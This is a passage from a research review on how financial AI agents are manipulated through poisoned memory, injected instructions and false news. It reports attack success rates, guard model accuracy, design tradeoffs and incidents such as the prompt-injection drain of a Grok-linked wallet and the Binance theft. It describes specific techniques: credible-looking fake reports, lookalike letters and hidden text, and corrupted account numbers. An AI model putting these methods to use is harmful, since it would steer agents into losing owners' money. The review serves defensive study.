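None of this shows that financial agents are easier to manipulate than others. Of Li and colleagues' 474 base cases, 124 concern economic harm, which covers unauthorised payments, purchases and transfers of resources. They give no separate success rate for those cases, but they do for leaks of private information, where corrupted records succeeded in 14.3% of direct tests and in 42.3% to 68.5% of delayed ones. This is close to the overall pattern, which is weak evidence that the type of harm makes little difference.

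MemoryDojo includes a banking environment, but Yang and colleagues' main figures pool it with office work, travel and messaging. Attack success varied by domain, but so did the attacker's goal. In banking the agent had to send $10 to a given account, while in travel it only had to recommend a particular hotel. An agent may well be more willing to recommend a hotel than to move money, so a lower success rate in banking would not show that banking agents have safer memories.

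The experiments on financial agents have the opposite weakness: they don't compare finance with other kinds of work. *TradeTrap*, which altered agents' position files, shows that false records can cost money, but not that a shopping agent with false records would do any better. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* addresses this section's question more directly. Its benchmark, CrAIBench, covers more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks, such as transferring tokens and trading, and more than 500 attack cases. Models were much more vulnerable to false memories than to injected prompts, so at least in cryptocurrency, resisting an immediate attack doesn't mean resisting one through memory. But Li and colleagues found the same for agents in general, so the difference may not be specific to finance.

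The best evidence against finance agents being especially exposed to delayed manipulation is a September 2026 study of structural distance, or how close old inputs stay to an agent's sensitive actions. Old inputs remained close in 96.9% of the pairs it examined in long-horizon tasks, compared with 33.8% in banking tasks, which use typed identifiers.

A typed identifier is a value with a fixed form and place, such as an account number or a transaction code. Anything an agent has read may shape an email it writes, but a bank transfer tool accepts an account number, an amount and perhaps a date, so most of what the agent read last month cannot enter the transfer. On this measure, banking is considerably less exposed than long tasks in general, contrary to the argument for special exposure.

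This has two limits. Closeness is not the same as a successful attack, and a third of the pairs is still a lot if each one could be a payment. More importantly, a false account number is itself a typed identifier, so the fixed form keeps out planted instructions but lets through corrupted records, which were the more successful attack in Li and colleagues' tests. Typed identifiers help most when software also checks where the value came from.

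The finding also applies only to the parts of finance that work this way. A trading agent that keeps notes on companies and reads them before each decision places orders in a fixed form, but its notes and its reasons for selling are free text. Its work probably resembles the long-horizon tasks more than the banking ones.

The evidence so far does not show that attacks on financial agents succeed more often than attacks on other agents. It fits better with the view that successful attacks cost more in finance, because they move money, and that exposure varies more within finance than between finance and other work.

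### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test would keep the model and memory system the same and change only the type of task. Researchers could write matched pairs of tasks, such as paying a supplier and sending a parcel to a customer. In both, the agent would read a message announcing a change (a new account number or a new address), do other work, and then handle a routine request that depends on the changed detail. If the attack succeeded more often in the payment tasks, that would suggest agents are more vulnerable to it in finance.

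The researchers would then need to vary three things:

- **The form of the detail.** In half of the tasks in each setting, the agent would take the detail from its own free-text notes. In the other half, it would have to choose from a list of stored identifiers. If success fell equally in both settings, the design would matter and the sector would not.
- **The timing.** Each attack should have an immediate and a delayed version, with equal effort spent on the wording of both. This would remove the main doubt about Li and colleagues' comparison.
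- **The history.** Some agents would start with an empty memory and others with a year of correct payments or deliveries. Financial records may protect an agent by outnumbering the false entry, and nobody has tested this with realistic ones.

The agents should be free to ask the user a question. The final request should require a real action, given what happened when Leong's agents only had to write a draft. The researchers should record storage, retrieval and use separately so they can tell a safe agent from one whose memory doesn't work.

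Sample size is a practical obstacle. Researchers would need about 350 independent runs in each setting to distinguish a success rate of 40% in finance from one of 30% elsewhere by the usual statistical standards. For a gap of five points, they would need about 1,500. MemoryDojo has 22 sequences made up only of banking tasks, so a 50% success rate among them would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Repeating the same sequences would not help much because the runs would share the same quirks, so researchers would need many more different tasks.

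MemoryDojo would still be the natural starting point, since it already has a banking environment, three others for comparison and five memory systems. It would mainly need attacker goals that match across immediate and delayed attacks, and enough banking tasks to report banking results separately.

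## How easily false news and injected instructions change financial decisions

A trading agent has a narrower job than a general assistant. It gets prices, news and a rule for when to buy or sell, and it returns an order in a fixed form. The experiments partly support the idea that this makes it hard to manipulate with a stranger's commands, which have nothing to do with its job, but they don't support it for false news, because the agent is supposed to act on news.

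### Why a strict trading policy stops commands but not false news

The largest test is Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes*, from October 2026, which covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Their small reference agent follows trends and holds at most one position at a time. In the main experiment, they inserted 25 pieces of false information and 20 injected instructions one at a time into the agent's news, testing each ten times on every stock. They also ran the agent 150 times without an attack, and its order never changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

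The instructions changed 14% of decisions and the false information changed 62%:

| Text added to the agent's news | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- |
| A single false fact, such as the arrest of the chief executive | 79.1% |
| An invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One false conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators, with advice to rely only on them | 52.5% |
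| A vague claim that sentiment has shifted | 50.7% |
| An instruction that claims authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| An instruction to replace the agent's instructions | 16.9% |
| An instruction to bypass a trading rule | 8.9% |
| An instruction to misuse a tool | 6.7% |

The last row is slightly unfair because this agent has no tools to misuse. Without it, the average for instructions is 16%.

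An injected order to ignore the trading rules conflicts with the agent's other instructions, and the agent usually keeps to its rules. But an agent that sells on a false report of the chief executive's arrest is following its policy, because its owner told it to treat news as evidence. Two of the false claims tested, each about 30 words long, changed the decision in every run on every stock.

If the report were true, selling might well be the right decision. The 62% therefore measures how strongly the agent responds to news, and only some of that response is a fault. The experiment included no matching true reports, so it can't show whether the agent treats true and false news differently. Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that sees only the text can't distinguish true reports from false ones, because a false report of an arrest can have the same wording as a real one.

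The 14% may also make the narrow mandate look safer than it is. Wang and Saxena used fixed attacks that they had not refined against the agent, and refinement made a large difference in Pulipaka and colleagues' memory experiment. Part of the agent's resistance may come from the fact that it can only buy, sell or hold, which is of little use to an attacker who wants it to send money or leak data.

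### The agent's plans and the wording of the news

An attack's success depended heavily on what the agent had been about to do. The invented indicator panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy and the real indicators in its input already supported a purchase. False facts changed 69% of planned holds and every planned purchase.

These comparisons also involve different companies, since the agent planned to hold ten of the stocks and buy the other five. The company clearly matters apart from the planned action, because the agent planned to hold both Amazon and Microsoft, but false information changed 87% of its decisions on Amazon and 34% on Microsoft.

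A conservative trading setting gave uneven protection. In a smaller test on five stocks, attacks changed 70% of decisions when the agent had an aggressive setting and 28% when it had a conservative one. The conservative setting stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent planned to hold, but attacks still changed 70% of decisions on the two it planned to buy. When the agent already owned shares, no attack changed its decisions. However, it was already going to sell, so the test could not detect the effect of an attack that told it to sell.

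Removing either the named source or the urgent wording from the false arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to zero, although the claim stayed the same. This suggests that the agent responds to signs of credibility rather than evidence, but Wang and Saxena tried each version only five times, on a single stock. The finding doesn't offer an easy defence, because genuine breaking news also has named sources and urgent wording. Reports that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions, so the agent did check which company a report was about.

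In tests on three stocks, a single false news item changed the agent's decision every time, even among 240 others. But the other items were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim. A real company would probably deny a false report of an arrest within hours, and other outlets would carry the denial. The experiment did not test how the agent would weigh the claim against a denial.

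### Larger and newer models

Larger models were only somewhat less vulnerable. When Wang and Saxena repeated five of the attacks on five stocks, the attacks changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of those of GPT-5, which reasons before it answers.

GPT-4o rejected every invented indicator panel, probably because it could compare the panel with the real indicators in its input. It still accepted 93% of the false facts. A table of prices doesn't show whether a chief executive is in custody, so even a better model would have nothing to check that claim against. GPT-5 was less susceptible to false facts, which changed 43% of its decisions and none on the two stocks where it had no position, but the invented panels changed 60%.

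A test can hide a model's weakness if it marks the false item as adversarial, as the main experiment did. In a separate comparison of four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked item. When the same items appeared as ordinary headlines, they changed 46% of Claude's decisions and 60% to 72% of the other three models' decisions. A firm that had tested Claude only with marked items would have concluded that it was immune. The rates for ordinary headlines are high partly because Wang and Saxena chose the 12 strongest items for this comparison.

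Wang and Saxena's review, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, includes tests of three newer models, all from fast, inexpensive product lines. Each model managed 300 shares and made 324 decisions, half of them after seeing an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash sold every time they saw the report, and GPT-5.6-luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the entire position.

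The models differed more when Wang and Saxena replayed real hoaxes. All three sold every time on the fake press release that cut $2.2 billion from the value of the technology company Emulex in 2000. But Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions on the false Associated Press post of 2013 and a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and 307 of those replies said the news needed confirmation. This is the best evidence that a model can question false news without being told to.

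However, testing a model on an old hoax can overstate how well it resists false news. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the Associated Press post named Barack Obama, as the original did, but in 96% when the post said "the President" instead. It often identified the version naming Obama as the 2013 hack, so it seems to have recognised the old hoax, which would not help it with a new one.

TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design in the review, now runs on GPT-6 Sol by default. Neither paper tested that model with false news, so it is unclear whether stronger models from late 2026 would sell or ask for confirmation, as Luna sometimes did.

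### Adding more agents, or controls outside the model

Many trading designs divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with a single agent, using eight stocks and 200 attacked runs for each:

| Design | How it decides | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One model reads everything and trades | 75% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
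| Hierarchy | Three analysts report to an aggregator, which briefs a trader | 9% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views twice, then a trader reads the discussion | 74% |

In the hierarchy, the aggregator compared the false claim with the other analysts' assessments and gave the trader a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until it looked like a consensus. The designs differed in whether the trader acted on the false story, which appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run of all three. A filter placed at the start would therefore have received the same text in each design.

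The hierarchy's 9% is hard to interpret, because an agent that never trades on news would score zero. To check for this, Wang and Saxena compared each design with its own normal decisions, which gave 10% for the hierarchy and 84% for the debate. But only one of the eight stocks led to a trade without an attack, so the test can't show whether the hierarchy would act on genuine bad news. The hierarchy's three analysts also read the same feed, so their opinions don't come from independent sources.

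Other controls act on the order. A broker could cap how much one unconfirmed report can change a position, so that a false headline triggers a $1,000 trade instead of a $16,000 one. Wang and Saxena propose this but have not tested it. Their review of 15 academic trading designs suggests that such controls are rare. No paper described an automatic halt that works without waiting for the language model, and none of the seven designs with published code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

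They estimated how much those controls would help in a simulated market for one thinly traded stock, with 400 agents that sold as often as the tested models had. A false headline pushed the price down by about 9.6%. An automatic trading halt reduced the fall to 1.1%, and limits on each agent's position and losses reduced it to 3.6%. Requiring a second source almost eliminated the fall, but the simulation assumed that no second source would repeat the hoax. When that check failed for half of the agents, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs.

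### What the changed decisions did to the account

A changed decision doesn't necessarily lose money. Wang and Saxena tested their reference agent on two months of real prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its owner's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. Each false item with an instruction to buy led to about $16,000 of purchases, roughly 80% of the $20,000 available.

One false item had little effect on the final balance. On average, the account ended $30 higher after false good news and $125 higher after false bad news, because ordinary price movements mattered more than a single trade. Repeating the false news throughout the period had larger effects:

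| Stock | Change from repeated good news | Change from repeated bad news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

The victims of false good news mostly gained because the attack made them buy shares that then rose. Micron accounts for much of the average gain, which would be about $590 without it. These accounts also took more risk. Their largest fall from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average, and nearly 17 points deeper for Microsoft. In a falling market, the same attack would probably have cost them money. An owner who checks only the balance might be pleased with the agent and never look for the cause of the gain.

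Two other experiments also found that attacks can raise returns. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tested a system that managed $1 million in ten large US stocks over 14 months, using a price forecast and a language model's score for each headline. Each attack altered one company's headlines on a single day, invisibly to a human reader, by either replacing letters in the company's name with lookalikes or adding hidden text. The researchers repeated this for each stock on each day it had news.

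Without an attack, the system returned 19.2%. The lookalike letters reduced that by 3.7 points on average, or about $37,000, and the hidden text by 3.2 points. The worst attack reduced the return by 17.7 points, while another raised it by 4.6. The system usually remained profitable, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack. But these attacks should be easier to block than a plausible false report, because ordinary software can remove hidden text and convert unusual letters before the model reads the input.

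In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the figures, causes or tone of genuine articles and fed the altered articles to a Bitcoin agent every day. Over 60 trading days in 2023, this changed 16 decisions (27%) but cut the agent's return only from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three simpler attacks changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%. When the agent also received a summary of past prices, the main attack changed 11 decisions instead of 16, an encouraging but small difference.

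That attack could also alter the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident, which someone who can only post news could not do. Without altered instructions, the attack changed 14 decisions, so most of its effect came from the articles.

### Credit, insurance, payments and compliance

Trading on a fixed rule is one of the narrowest jobs a financial agent can do. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 31 simulated financial workflows drawn from regulatory cases, including loan approvals, insurance claims and checks for money laundering. The agents' tools could change a database, so the researchers could see whether an attack led to a forbidden action.

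They identified 107 weaknesses and tried eight methods on each, for 856 attacks. The methods included injected commands, role play, false claims of authority and emotional appeals. In these tests, the attacker generally deals with the agent directly, like a dishonest customer, instead of posting news for it to find. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against three of the models, and the average for all ten:

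| Area | Qwen3-Max | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average of ten models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance | 65.2% | 50.0% | 4.5% | 34.0% |
| Risk management | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% |
| Compliance and money laundering | 52.1% | 25.0% | 11.5% | 30.4% |
| Securities and investment | 53.7% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 25.9% |
| Payments | 41.1% | 34.8% | 8.9% | 24.8% |
| Credit and lending | 41.3% | 26.1% | 2.7% | 17.4% |

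Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that credit is safer because lenders use explicit thresholds, while insurance claims involve exceptions and judgement. This would support the idea that a narrow mandate protects an agent. But they group the tasks oddly, putting an insurance claims review and the approval of payment merchants under credit, and a cross-border payment review under securities. The differences between areas are therefore a rough guide at best.

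The choice of model mattered more than the area. The average attack success rate ranged from 50.0% against Qwen3-Max to 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Even against Haiku, at least one of the eight methods worked on 26% of the weaknesses, and a real attacker could try all eight.

FinVault also weakens the case that financial agents in general resist commands. Attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions succeeded in 48.6% of cases, far above the rates for Wang and Saxena's trading agent. The two experiments used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the trading agent's low rate seems specific to agents that follow a fixed rule and have no tools, whereas many financial agents have tools and no fixed rule.

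Separate guard models, which screen requests for attacks, were not accurate enough to fill the gap:

| Guard model | Attacks detected | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

In testing, Llama Guard 3 flagged ordinary requests more often than attacks. If a bank received 1,000 requests, ten of them attacks, Llama Guard 4 would catch about six of the attacks at its test rates, but it would also stop nearly 300 genuine requests. The rates could differ in a real bank, and Zeng and colleagues note that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of real financial operations.

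### False news that the agent saves

False news normally affects an agent's decisions immediately. Wang and Saxena's reference agent has no memory, so a false report affects a day's decision only if it is still in that day's news. An attacker must therefore keep posting false reports to keep influencing the agent, which gives other people more chances to notice.

An agent that saves a false news report could act on it days later, which would be delayed manipulation. Suppose the agent notes on Monday that a company's chief executive has been arrested, and the company denies the story on Tuesday. If the agent doesn't connect the denial to its note, it may still sell the company's shares on Thursday.

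The experiments on trading agents come close to testing this case but don't isolate it. The system in Rizvani and colleagues' test averages its headline scores over seven days, so one altered headline affects decisions for a week. This is a short and simple form of persistence, because the system keeps only the score and not the story. The Bitcoin agent in Liu and colleagues' test stores news and its own earlier outputs. But it received new false articles every day, so the results can't separate the effect of stored material from the effect of new articles.

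Wang and Saxena audited the published code of seven designs. Four of them save memories or other text and reuse it without checking the content, so a false report could affect later decisions. In TradingAgents, injected text could pass for a record of an earlier decision and the lesson drawn from it. Nobody appears to have measured how often a false report stored this way leads to a bad trade.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

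Researchers could test whether a narrow mandate protects against injected commands by giving the same model three jobs: trading on a fixed rule without tools, the same trading with access to payments, and general financial assistance. They would put equal effort into refining the attacks for each. If refined commands still changed only about 14% of the trader's decisions but succeeded far more often against the assistant, the narrow mandate would explain the trader's resistance. If the commands succeeded much more often once the trader could make payments, its resistance would come mostly from its lack of tools.

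False news needs a different test because an agent that ignores all news would pass the existing ones. Each false report should have a true counterpart of the same kind, and some runs should include a denial or a report from a second outlet. An agent that acted on 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones would be well protected, while one that acted on 10% of both would have the same attack success rate but be useless for trading on news. The hierarchical design is the obvious one to test first, using the models that trading software now uses by default.

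Researchers could add a test of memory by showing agents the false report on Monday and the denial on Tuesday, then asking them to make an ordinary trading decision on Thursday. They would compare agents that saved both stories, only the false one, or neither. They should also record whether the agent made the trade the attacker wanted and what happened to the account, since a count of changed decisions doesn't distinguish a harmless adjustment from a ruinous sale.

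## What a compromised decision could cost

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works, but a firm deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs to know what a success would cost. For an error that repeats until someone notices it, a rough estimate is

L = a × n × d × (1 − r)

where a is the amount lost per harmful action, n is the number of harmful actions per day, d is the number of days until someone finds the problem, and r is the share of the money recovered. The estimate leaves out fines and the cost of putting things right, which can exceed the stolen sum.

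### The supplier payments, worked through

Suppose the agent with the false account number pays that supplier two invoices of $48,000 a week. The company discovers the error after four weeks, when the supplier complains, and recovers 25% of the money. These figures are illustrative. The agent makes eight false payments, and the company loses

L = 48,000 × 2/7 × 28 × 0.75 = $288,000

Halving the detection time halves the loss to $144,000 if the recovery rate stays the same. The rate would probably improve, because money is easier to recover soon after it is sent. Suppose the bank can recover only payments made in the past week. After four weeks the company would recover two payments out of eight, which is the 25% assumed above. After two weeks it would recover two out of four and lose $96,000. A company that asked its largest suppliers every Friday which invoices were still unpaid could get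 much of this benefit without knowing anything about attacks on agents.

Now suppose a person must approve every payment above $10,000, which includes all eight. A reviewer who checks them only against the invoices and the agent's notes approves them all, so the company still loses $288,000. A reviewer who phones the supplier, using a number from a verified file, stops the first payment.

Most reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If a reviewer phones about a share p of payments, chosen at random, and the first call exposes the attack, the expected number of false payments is

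(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)⁸

| Arrangement | False payments | Loss after 25% recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No approval, error found after four weeks | 8 | $288,000 |
| No approval, error found after two weeks | 4 | $144,000 |
| Reviewer relies on the agent's notes | 8 | $288,000 |
| Reviewer phones about one payment in ten | 5.1 on average | About $185,000 |
| Reviewer phones about half | 1.0 on average | About $36,000 |
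| Reviewer phones about every payment | 0 | $0 |

Even occasional calls help if they are random, but people have habits. If half of all reviewers always phone and the other half never do, the average loss is $144,000, four times the loss when every reviewer phones for roughly half of the payments. Software that picks payments at random for a call would avoid this problem.

The $10,000 threshold also leaves smaller suppliers exposed. If the attacker had impersonated a supplier with two $9,000 invoices a week, no payment would have reached the reviewer, and the company would have lost $54,000 over the same four weeks.

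Approval can fail at the top of a company too. *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, reports that in February 2025 North Korean hackers tricked the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit into authorising a transaction that looked routine. His approval gave the hackers control of the exchange's system, and they stole $1.5 billion.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In trading, each harmful action can be tiny and the total still enormous. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the broker neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure back almost a decade:

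1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the part of the code that counted executed shares and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, ordinary customer orders reached that server and turned Power Peg on. It kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer tell when a customer's order was complete.

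Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions. The average loss was about $115 per execution, but Knight was making roughly 89,000 executions a minute. If the losses built up steadily, stopping the system after ten minutes would have limited them to about $100 million.

Knight had several chances to stop it. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on them too.

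The Knight case shows that a stored fault can stay harmless for seven years until a routine request triggers it. It is not evidence of how easily someone can manipulate an agent, because no attacker or language model was involved. The Market Access Rule was not enough to contain the damage, even though it already required controls that might have done so.

An earlier incident at Knight is closer to a corrupted record. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data to generate live quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could make the same kind of error. A company that deletes a false account number from an agent's memory without asking how it got there would repeat this mistake.

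### The false Associated Press post

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by almost 1%, which briefly removed about $136 billion from their combined market value. Prices recovered within minutes, after the news agency and the White House denied the report.

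The $136 billion is a poor measure of the damage, because almost all shareholders kept their shares, which recovered their value the same afternoon. Those who sold during the fall lost money to those who bought from them. The episode shows that one false message from a trusted source can move an entire market before anyone checks it, and that a market can correct itself quickly when the truth is easy to establish.

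### How much AI mattered in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, and the sister of the country's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation". The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the exchange's account of the campaign, which began in June.

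A Binance engineer looking for an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. The company replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his role and his colleagues. In September, they lured another employee into a fake job interview and infected his work computer through a coding assignment. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' devices, where they found permission to deploy software. Nine days later, they used that permission to reach the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets.

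Experts disagree about the part AI played. The day after the theft, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign of it, but Binance had not yet published its report. In *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, Constantin (2026) reports that experts interviewed by Bloomberg think the hackers may have used AI to research targets and deceive employees. Nobody has confirmed this, although the headline states AI use as fact.

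Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI was the new element in the Binance hack. He argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the rest of the attack used familiar methods and that "none of it required a model". Tech Trenches' *The $6.3B Binance Hack Started With Familiar Mistakes* goes further, describing the internal AI as "a tool with too much reach" and arguing that its access mattered more than its intelligence.

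This last view fits the known facts best. The AI tool helped the attackers move from one computer to others, but it did not choose or approve the payments. The theft is strong evidence of what excessive access can cost, but it provides little evidence about agents that make bad financial decisions because of something in their memory.

### Losses by cryptocurrency agents

Documented losses by agents that control cryptocurrency directly are far smaller. In May 2026, an attacker took tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database lists a news report for each figure.

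A service called Bankr had created the wallet automatically and let Grok's account on the social network X control it. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, then used a coded message to get the transfer authorised. The attack resembles the two stages of delayed manipulation, except that the attacker first changed the agent's permissions rather than its memory. Bankr said about 80% of the money came back, leaving roughly $30,000 to $40,000 unrecovered.

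An agent called Lobstar Wilde lost more without being attacked. An OpenAI employee had given it a wallet containing $50,000 and let it trade and post on X. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in its name and gave it 5% of the supply, or 52 million tokens. In February 2026, the agent tried to send about $300 worth of the tokens to someone who had asked for money, but sent all 52 million.

The agent's developer, pashpashpash, explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that the agent's session had crashed. The developer started a new one and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it recovered its personality and its habit of giving tokens away, but not the knowledge that it already held a fortune. After buying the $300 worth of tokens, it checked its balance and assumed everything came from the purchase. Checking the balance before the purchase as well would have prevented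 the mistake.

The developer put the loss at $450,000, but Finder's *What happens to your money* gives about a quarter of a million dollars, citing the agent's own account. Both figures are doubtful measures of harm, because selling 5% of a little-known token at once would probably push its price down sharply. The agent also ended the day with over $300,000, thanks to fees from the trading that its mistake attracted.

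Attackers can also compromise an agent through its software. In April 2026, a code change co-written by Anthropic's Claude Opus added a malicious package to an autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026). The package let a North Korean group access users' wallets, but the incident entry gives no total for the losses.

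None of these incidents is a clear case of false information planted in memory and used later. They are also weak evidence of how common agent losses are, because anyone can see a transfer on a public blockchain, whereas a company that pays a thief's bank account may tell only its bank and its insurer. Larger losses are possible as more people connect agents to funded accounts. In August, Binance launched a service that lets agents trade on customers' accounts. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) notes that the service has no built-in loss limits. Customers have to cap the risk themselves by limiting a sub-account.

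### Costs beyond the missing money

Besides its trading loss, Knight paid a $12 million SEC fine, less than 3% of that loss, and the settlement required it to pay for an independent review of its controls. The loss also left Knight with serious problems meeting its capital requirements, and it merged with another trading firm within a year. Some other investors bought or sold at much worse prices than they would otherwise have got, because in 37 stocks Knight's orders made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

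A wrong loan decision can be expensive even if no money goes missing. Suppose an agent assesses 200 applications a day and a false entry in its memory leads it to refuse 1% of them wrongly. After 20 working days, 40 of its 4,000 decisions are wrong. If the bank kept a record of provenance, it could find the decisions that used the false entry and reopen those 40 for $2,000, at $50 each. Without that record, it might have to reopen all 4,000 for $200,000, before paying any compensation. The applicants may also have lost a house or paid more to borrow elsewhere, and those losses would not appear in the bank's accounts.

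The loss formula fits compliance errors worst. If a false memory leads an agent to dismiss a warning about a money launderer, the bank loses nothing at first and may earn fees from the account. A later fine would depend largely on how weak the bank's controls were and how long the problem lasted, so a small transaction could lead to a large penalty.

Firms may also owe customers an explanation. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that people in the UK generally have the right to know when a firm makes decisions about them without meaningful human review, and to ask for a person to review those decisions. One discovered error could therefore lead many customers to request reviews of decisions that were correct.

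### Getting the money back

The share recovered depends heavily on how the money moved:

| Route | Ways to recover the money | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card | The customer disputes the charge and the card issuer reverses it | The seller can contest the dispute, and the customer may have authorised the agent |
| Bank transfer | The sending bank asks the receiving bank to return the money | The thief may already have moved it |
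| Securities | The exchange cancels a trade at a clearly wrong price, or the owner trades back | Trades at ordinary market prices stand |
| Cryptocurrency | The issuer freezes the coins, or the recipient returns them | Some coins, including bitcoin, have no issuer that can freeze them |

With securities, the amount at risk is usually the change in price, not the size of the order. If an agent sells $16,000 of shares because of a false report and buys them back after a 5% rise, its owner loses about $800 plus costs. If the agent instead sends $16,000 to a thief, the owner can lose all of it.

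Cryptocurrency is harder to recover, but recovery is sometimes possible. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that once a wallet has signed and sent a transfer, recovery depends on counterparties, public pressure or the police. In the Binance theft, companies such as Circle and Tether, which issue digital coins tied to ordinary currencies, froze some of what the thieves took. The exchange reported that about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz cite an estimate by the analytics firm TRM Labs that the hackers had moved $2.4 billion beyond any issuer's reach.

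Stopping further losses was also difficult. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* describes how the attackers used a feature of the Ethereum network to keep moving funds after the exchange halted withdrawals. A kill switch at the exchange could not cancel rights the attackers had already recorded on the blockchain.

Binance also said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, which is different from recovering them from the thieves. The exchange set aside its own funds to cover customers' losses, so it bore most of the unrecovered loss itself. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt and passed the loss on to its customers.

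### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Retail brokers mostly leave customers to bear the losses. Finder compared the terms for AI trading at Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Their protections differ much more. Coinbase offers a separate sub-account with caps on capital and trade size, while Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account, and its disclosures don't describe a separate one.

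Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer told an agent to do with what it did, which could help if the agent disobeyed. But if the customer had told it to sell on bad news and the news was false, the sale would still match the instruction.

US investors can't rely on the usual insurance either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and assets are missing. It doesn't cover losses from a bad trade in an account at a solvent broker. In June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an AI agent makes the decision, and Finder had found no public reply by August.

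UK bank customers may be better protected. When a fraudster tricks a consumer into sending a bank transfer, the sending firm must usually reimburse the victim, up to £85,000, and the receiving firm bears half the cost. Freshfields suggests that regulators could treat fraud involving agents similarly. If a false memory led an agent to send £4,000 of rent to a thief, each firm would then pay about £2,000. This is only an analogy, and the scheme would not help a large company that had paid a false supplier, since it is meant for consumers and the smallest organisations.

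Under such a scheme, both banks would have a reason to prevent the loss. The sending bank could question a new payee, and the receiving bank could look for accounts that thieves use. Terms like Wells Fargo's, which treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised, weaken this incentive because they leave the bank with less to lose.

The agent's developer may be best placed to fix its memory, but often has no direct duty to the person who lost the money. Freshfields advises financial firms to consider sharing the risk with developers by contract. A large bank may be able to negotiate this, but a customer who downloads a free agent has little chance. Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025), in *The Next Wave Arrives*, a report by the US research centre FinRegLab, found that responsibility for errors was among the most urgent issues their interviewees raised. They thought it needed clarifying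 for merchants as well as for consumers, banks and developers.

### When many agents make the same mistake

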